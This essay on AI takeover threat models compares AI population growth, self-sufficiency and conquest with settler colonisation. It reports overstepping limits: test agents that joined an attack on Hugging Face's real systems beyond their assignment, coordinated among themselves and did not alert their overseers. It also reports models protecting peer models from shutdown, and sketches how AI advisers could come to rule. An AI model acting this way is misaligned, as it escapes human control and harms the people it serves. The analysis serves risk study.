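In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, because the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold. At that rate the AI population would double every eleven weeks, compared with almost four years for New Zealand's settler population at its fastest.

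The tenfold figure is the weaker of the two. It comes partly from prices, which fell about 500-fold in under three years for models that did equally well on one common test, but prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept less profit. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the figure by noting that training methods and training compute were together improving at about the same rate. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses lower figures, with chip production doubling about every year and the number of copies each chip can run more than tripling, which implies at least sixfold growth.

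| Population | Multiplies each year by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 1.04 | 18 years |
| New Zealand settlers, 1858–64 | 1.19 | 3.9 years |
| AI, if only the compute for running it grows (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 | 9 months |
| AI, cautious scenario (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 5 | 5 months |
| AI, from 80,000 Hours' figures | 6 | 5 months |
| AI, trend in early 2025 (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25 | 11 weeks |

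The cautious scenario covers the decade after AI matches human researchers, and assumes that a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine 100,000 AI systems as good as expert researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers. The number of AI systems would match the number of human researchers in 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, or in almost three years if it grew fivefold a year. New Zealand's settler population, at its fastest rate of growth, would have taken 26 years to increase a hundredfold.

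These rates are for models of a fixed ability. In practice, companies use much of the gain for more capable models, which need more compute per copy, so the number of copies grows more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes their figure too low as a measure of useful work, because a smarter model can be worth more than several ordinary ones. They expect power to run short after training runs have grown another 10,000-fold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is a fifth of what Karnofsky assumed.

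The slowest AI growth rate in the table is about five times New Zealand's fastest. Such fast growth also makes the uncertainty about how many digital workers exist today less important. At sixfold growth, a population goes from the bottom of Epoch AI's range to the top in under four years.

### Why a copy is not a settler

Settlers took land by living on it, but a new copy of an AI model occupies nobody's land. It runs on chips and electricity that its owner has already paid for, and it usually does a task that a person has given it. The data centres that house the chips need land and power, but people still decide where to build them.

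Extra copies of an AI may also add less than extra settlers did. A farmer on new land could grow about as much as the farmer before him. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for AI researchers duplicating one another's work and for discoveries becoming harder to find. 80,000 Hours argues that, without robots, extra thinking would eventually lose its value. It imagines a world where everybody already has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision, and another chip earns less than it costs.

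AI differs most from settlers in how long it can stay. Settlers made conquest permanent because they fed themselves, raised children and were very hard to remove. An owner can shut down an AI population in minutes by cutting the power. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder AI systems that turned against people, but he expects a large population of them to find servers that their opponents could not shut down.

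Numbers alone would therefore not enable AI to hold territory, though they helped the settlers of Ohio and New Zealand do so. AI would also need machines that could build, repair and guard things.

### What AI needs from people

In most of the wars, settlers had more secure supplies than their Indigenous opponents, but for now AI has less secure supplies than humans. People grew food long before they had computers, while every AI system depends on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make chips. AI resembles the Native nations that fought with imported gunpowder, except that it depends on others for everything.

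In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a criterion for when this dependence would end. She defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need enough robots to keep the power on and maintain the buildings. More efficient software would allow some growth, but eventually the robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power plants. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive events such as solar storms.

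Ability alone would not meet this definition. An AI system might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people were still running it when they died, the system might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra thinks companies would close this gap within a couple of years, because automating their own supply chain would be so profitable. She expects a period when a few people still do odd jobs along the chain and nobody knows whether the machines could run it without them.

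### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient (*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Asterisk magazine, 2026). Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

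Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. He watched delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still uncommon. He expects a similar delay for humanoid robots. Their hands lack the fine touch of human ones, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not worth buying. He would allow ten to twenty years after a good prototype to make 100 million or more.

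Cotra thinks robots are limited more by poor control than by poor hardware. If so, better AI would improve the robots that factories are already making, and it would be worth projecting the growth in their numbers. She also thinks very capable AI might invent small self-copying machines modelled on living cells and need few ordinary robots, though Lee considers this less likely.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip plants disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart them, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are scarce and valuable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, as a new employee would.

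Lee asks a good question, but he assumes people would leave all at once. If companies automate the plants gradually, AI systems would learn while the experts were still there to correct them. His argument is stronger for the thousands of less profitable jobs farther up the supply chain, such as maintaining one mine or one kind of pump, where nobody has much reason to pay for the training.

### Robots at the end of 2026

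In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found in *Where Autonomy Works* that autonomous robots were already delivering food and picking goods in warehouses, but that most robotic assembly and household work was still confined to laboratories. The robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. They also rarely showed that they could apply a skill to new objects or places, which Rivière and Denain considered the main obstacle. Tests that autumn addressed whether software or hardware was holding robots back.

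General-purpose language models then became much better at controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. By its fifth attempt, the model had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot, with thirty attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 per cent two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. Because the test was the same, most of the gain must have come from the model, as Cotra's argument would predict.

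Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and taking a part from a conveyor and fitting it onto a cart. All the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

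Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares many such tests. It measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores a leading robot model of 2024. Those odds had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they had doubled every five weeks. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. If the recent pace lasted another year, it would finish nine in ten, at about $12 each. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. Playground sells robot evaluations, and the faster projection rests on only three months of progress, so the gap between the two projections is a fair measure of the uncertainty.

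Touch may matter less than Lee supposed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who designed a set of robot challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected using a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but a company's robots did both with vision alone. They were unreliable, though, with an average success rate on his challenges of about 52 per cent, according to Rivière and Denain.

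Factories are also making many more robots. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). Other counts are as low as 19,100. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

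By Counterpoint's figures, which 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, more than 60 per cent of these robots went to entertainment, research and education rather than industrial work. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots together. If yearly output starts at 44,000 and quadruples each year, it would pass four million in a little over three years, or in almost seven if it only doubles.

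So far the evidence favours Cotra on control, but it is barely relevant to Lee's point about durability. These tests all measure whether a robot finishes a short task, and none shows that it could work for months without a repair.

### How fast automated industry could grow

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, industry could grow much as a settler colony did, with each generation of workers helping to produce the next. Its growth rate would depend on its output, how much of that output it reinvested and how quickly its equipment wore out.

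Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 of machinery makes $80 of goods a year and $10 of it wears out. An economy that turns everything it makes into new machinery grows by 70% a year and doubles in about a year. If it reinvests only a fifth, or $16, it grows by 6% a year and takes almost twelve years to double. Today's economies could not gain much by reinvesting everything because they would have no workers for the new machines, a limit that robots would remove.

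In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make two rough estimates of how long robots and the factories that build them would take to double. The first starts from American factories, which produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment, and so would need about two years to produce their own worth. Working day and night under better management would shorten this. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would cost far more than using existing ones, which would lengthen that time. Both methods give a doubling time of roughly a year, whereas the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

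Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to first direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Much later, they think, the number of robots could double in days or weeks, because fruit flies and rats multiply that fast despite having complicated bodies. This comparison suggests that such growth is physically possible, but it is little evidence of what engineers could build.

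*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses better data. The United States government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Damon Binder used these records to calculate how fast the whole system could expand, at most, if it needed no human labour and put all its output into growth. It would double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If half its output went to goods for people, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

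Growth would be slower at first. Binder thinks that if AI could do all human thinking today, overall production would take several years to double, because there are so few robots and machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, and suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make at least 100 million robots a year.

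Jobs that robots cannot do could limit how much production grows. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people would retrain and move to wherever the work was. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs its repair crew in Chile.

Durability also matters. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked nonstop. It would do about $5,000 of work in a week. If it then had to go back to the factory, as in Lee's example, the repair would have to cost less than that, and robots would have to do it.

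These calculations show that an automated economy could plausibly double in one to two years, at least twice as fast as New Zealand's settler population at its peak growth rate. They do not show when robots will be good enough to start that growth. The estimates also imply that AI would build things much more slowly than it copies itself, so its numbers could grow much faster than its supply for years.

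### Taking control before self-sufficiency

That delay would protect people only if AI had to be self-sufficient before it could take over, which Cotra herself doubts. AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would stop running, but she thinks they might gain lasting control while still relying on people for essential physical work. Amodei makes the related point that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

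New Zealand's settlers needed British soldiers and money to invade the Waikato, and the Crown had confiscated much of the land there before they could manage without that help. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI that still depends on outside suppliers. Traders and rival empires also kept selling gunpowder to Native nations that could not make it, and AI's suppliers have the same reason to continue as long as running AI is profitable. Binder thinks that if one state or country restricted automated industry, another would accept it and collect the profits.

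But dependence can force a government to give way, as Rhodesia's did when South Africa held back fuel and ammunition. People could similarly cut off AI's supplies. Closing the chip plants would stop its growth but leave existing chips running, while cutting the power would stop those chips too. Either would cause heavy losses for people who had come to rely on AI, so they would have to recognise the danger early and be willing to accept them.

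The number of people AI needs would matter as much as whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep AIs running. If even a small part of that workforce refused to work, it could do serious damage, and it would be hard to threaten or bribe them all. If robots reduced the number to a few thousand, a takeover would need only that many people to cooperate, willingly or not. Lee doubts the number could fall so low while robots still needed human help, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. He does think AI could direct a whole society of workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

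The objection is therefore right that AI could take over before it is self-sufficient. Human control of supply is still a large advantage, probably the largest people have, but it would shrink with every job robots took over. Cotra guesses that the supply chain needs tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track that number each year.

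## How AI compares with settlers in weapons and unity

Weapons and disunity explained less of the lasting losses in the four wars than settler growth and logistics did. They could matter more in an AI takeover if AI systems gained control through human allies before they had their own factories. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are the best-known historical comparison for that kind of takeover.

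### Quick conquest with local allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued from three cases that a small force can sometimes conquer a far larger society with only modest advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, though in several battles his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder.

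Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He argues that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had practised on other peoples first. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later that year, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing allies for the next battle.

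He applies this to AI by imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. Their human followers, who might have joined for their own reasons, as kūpapa did, put down any rebellions.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. After readers raised the role of disease, he added the caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading more history. The caveat deserves more weight than he gives it. Cortés conquered a large inland empire in Mexico while smallpox struck it, and Pizarro conquered another after arriving amid an epidemic and a civil war. Afonso had neither to help him, but he wanted only ports.

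Readers of the talk also pointed out that the Spanish at first left local rulers and tribute systems in place, and only governed directly much later. This kind of conquest works best where there is a central authority to capture. The Mapuche, who held off the Spanish for so long, had no emperor to seize. Humanity has nearly two hundred governments, which offers some protection, though many of them rely on AI from the same few companies.

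### Slow displacement by numbers

Other writers on AI risk prefer a comparison with the British colonisation of Australia. Settlers there occupied one district after another without needing to capture an emperor, and their numbers, livestock and laws made each change permanent. In the AI version, automated industry would take over more and more land, energy and work, possibly without a decisive battle, until people had lost control of the resources they depended on.

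The two comparisons suggest different warning signs. A takeover like Cortés's could happen while AI still had few robots. Its signs would be AI systems that hid their dealings with one another, commanders who could no longer overrule their AI advisers, or a political faction that owed its power to AI and was afraid to give it up. The signs of displacement would be the number of robots and automated factories, and how few workers the supply chain still needed. A government that watched only for robots or only for plots could miss the other kind of takeover, since a quick conquest might need few robots and every step of a displacement could be legal.

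Displacement could also follow a quick conquest. In the Waikato, British soldiers and Māori allies helped win the land, and the growing settler population then held it.

### Weapons that run on software

The world's weapons belong to people, but Kokotajlo thinks AI could gain a military advantage without inventing any new ones. It might fly drones, aim missile defences, analyse intelligence, break into computers or spread propaganda better than people can. Armed forces have good reasons to give it this work, and as they do, they come to depend on software to use their own weapons.

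Many Native nations had good guns but no way to make powder. The United States military had a milder version of this problem in 2026. In February the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first of their kind on classified military networks, and the military struggled to remove them from critical systems, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

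By September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Later that month a federal appeals court upheld its blacklisting of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

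The military therefore depended on its supplier, but it could buy from other companies, as Native nations bought from rival colonies. It also had legal power over its supplier, which Native nations never had over theirs. Changing suppliers still took about eight months, longer than Pontiac's siege of Detroit.

AI also differs from gunpowder because a model keeps making choices after its buyer installs it. If AI became the opponent, the closer precedent would be King Philip's War, when Native peoples fought their own powder suppliers. People would need weapons that worked without AI, or AI they could trust to fight on their side.

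Guarding an arsenal helps even less against cyberattacks, because the software is the weapon. In 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents often recognised that this was outside their assignment, and most carried on. They were trying to beat the test, so the attack required no wish for power or hostility towards people.

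### Separate bargains among people

Rival states and AI companies face choices much like those of the nations around the Great Lakes. All of them might be safer if nobody gave AI control of weapons or raced to build more capable systems. But a state that holds back alone may fall behind its enemies, and a company that holds back alone may lose its customers. Like the ten nations in the earlier example, each has good reason to hold back only if it is fairly sure enough others will too.

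Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how little one company can achieve by restricting the use of its models. After Anthropic refused to change its terms, the Pentagon turned to other AI companies, just as Harrison could turn to any leader willing to sell land. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with these companies appear to give the military more control over how it uses their models.

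Shared alarm can bring rivals together, as alarm at Amherst's policies did in 1763. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" in which to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards. But the letter was a warning, and signing it required little of the companies.

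Governments can go further by making companies obey the same rules, much as Congress made people who opposed its wars help pay for them. No authority can make rival governments obey, so an agreement between them would depend on each being able to check that the others were keeping it.

### Whether AI systems would unite

Disunity among the conquerors did not save the people they conquered. Cortés fought a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought each other. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to take over even while they compete fiercely. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, raises the more hopeful possibility that people could ally with some AI systems against others.

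The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that AI agents can organise without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had set the agents to work independently, but about 1,200 found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work under a leader. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

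However, those agents were a small fraction of the total. They were also all trying to pass the same test, which makes them more like members of one nation than a confederacy of nations with different interests. The outside investigation covered only a narrow part of the episode and relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence.

AI models from different companies may protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, from six developers, acted to protect another model from being shut down, though none had been instructed to. One reason for caution is that Google DeepMind traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Dawn Song, who led the newer research, told Fortune that its prompts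 never mentioned protecting a peer. If the result holds up outside experiments, buying AI from several suppliers would protect an army less than buying gunpowder from several colonies protected a Native nation.

AI systems cooperate much less when their interests conflict. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In its version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, and every model defected when it played only once.

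Contracts and neutral mediators did most to restore cooperation. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Whatever the other player does, cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. Tecumseh wanted a similar rule that would make separate land sales worthless, but he couldn't enforce it. AI systems would also need a way to enforce their agreements, and if they relied on human courts, people could refuse to help.

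Other experiments found failures that self-interest does not explain:

- In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models shared the cost of avoiding a collective loss. None of them stopped contributing, even when their partners' behaviour made every contribution a waste.
- In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), helping cost nothing, and the instructions were to earn as much as possible for the group. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

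Differences between AI systems can also break up their cooperation. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models act as competing sellers. Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war. Suppose, for example, that a seller earns 10 a round at the high price, or 14 once by undercutting and 8 a round after that. Keeping the price high pays if the seller values profit in the next round at more than two-thirds as much as the same profit now. The researchers told some sellers to maximise profit over a long period. These patient sellers should collude more easily than short-sighted ones.

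| AI sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Different goals, unequal information and a fourth or fifth seller helped buyers. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Using AI systems with different aims and data might therefore make collusion harder, though results about prices may not carry over to a conspiracy with far more at stake.

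AI models do not automatically side with other AI. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer attributed to seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled AI, and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled human. The rate fell to 6.9 per cent when the label named a rival family of models, so the models followed human mistakes more often than those of a rival AI. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

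Together, the experiments suggest that AI systems with a common goal can unite quickly, while those with conflicting goals may stay divided. People could benefit from such divisions, as Native nations did from the rivalry between France and Britain. But France and Britain later made peace without their Native allies' consent. AI systems that had helped people against a rival system could also make peace with it on terms that left people out.

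### How AI differs from settlers

People build and train every AI system, whereas no Indigenous nation trained the settlers who took its land. Kraus (2025) emphasizes this advantage in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training could give AI strange goals, much as evolution gave humans a taste for junk food. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. AI companies also have to sell useful products and obey laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

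Yudkowsky and Soares reply that safe tests on weaker systems may reveal little about one that could kill everyone. Kraus sees no reason to expect such a sudden jump in ability between the two. If abilities improve gradually, people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

AI may also have no aims that conflict with human ones. Bales guesses that it will not seek unlimited power, and points out that a system with a narrow task, such as advising on a single share trade, would gain little from running a country. This is a fair objection to comparing AI to Cortés. It is weaker against the Australian comparison, because many graziers had no particular wish to harm Aboriginal people, yet their pursuit of grass and water still ruined the people who already lived there.

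Bales also argues that trade might suit AI better than force. An attack would be risky because people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. Trade would let AI benefit from human labour and make people less likely to shut it down. But trade protects the weaker side only while that side has something to offer and could make a war expensive. In the earlier bargaining example, the price of the nation's land fell to nothing once the settlers had a standing army.

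Bales thinks AI would have most reason to control people if it were strong enough to do so but still needed their work or feared their resistance. A much stronger system might leave them alone. Wolfe's contrast between colonisers who want labour and settlers who want land suggests a worse outcome. Bales also notes that AI with no use for people would have one less reason to avoid harming them.

For now, AI's limited abilities are an important protection. Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR that October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's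 own internal report.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Models that are safe only because their abilities are limited can stop being safe as they improve. Similarly, the thousand or so people who landed at Sydney Cove in 1788 were no threat to most of Australia at first.

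### Losing control without a war

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI filled these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to people. Each replacement of people by AI could be legal, profitable and popular.

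These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would grow richer and could lobby for rules that suited them. A government that raised most of its revenue from those companies would depend less on taxing wages, and one with automated police and soldiers would depend less on public consent. People might keep the right to vote but have little power to enforce the result. After the wars, Māori had only four of the seventy-six seats in New Zealand's Parliament.

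Bales distinguishes the power to build a good life from influence over how civilisation develops. AI could increase the first, for example by curing diseases, while reducing the second. People might be healthier and richer than ever and still lose something close to sovereignty. They might also resist less than the Indigenous nations did, since most of those nations could see that they were losing their land.

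Kulveit and his colleagues describe a risk rather than a certainty. Voters could tax automated companies, keep some decisions for people and use AI to watch over their governments, but they would have to do so while governments and companies still needed them. Ngāti Maniapoto, by contrast, let the surveyors into the King Country without first securing their own right to govern it.
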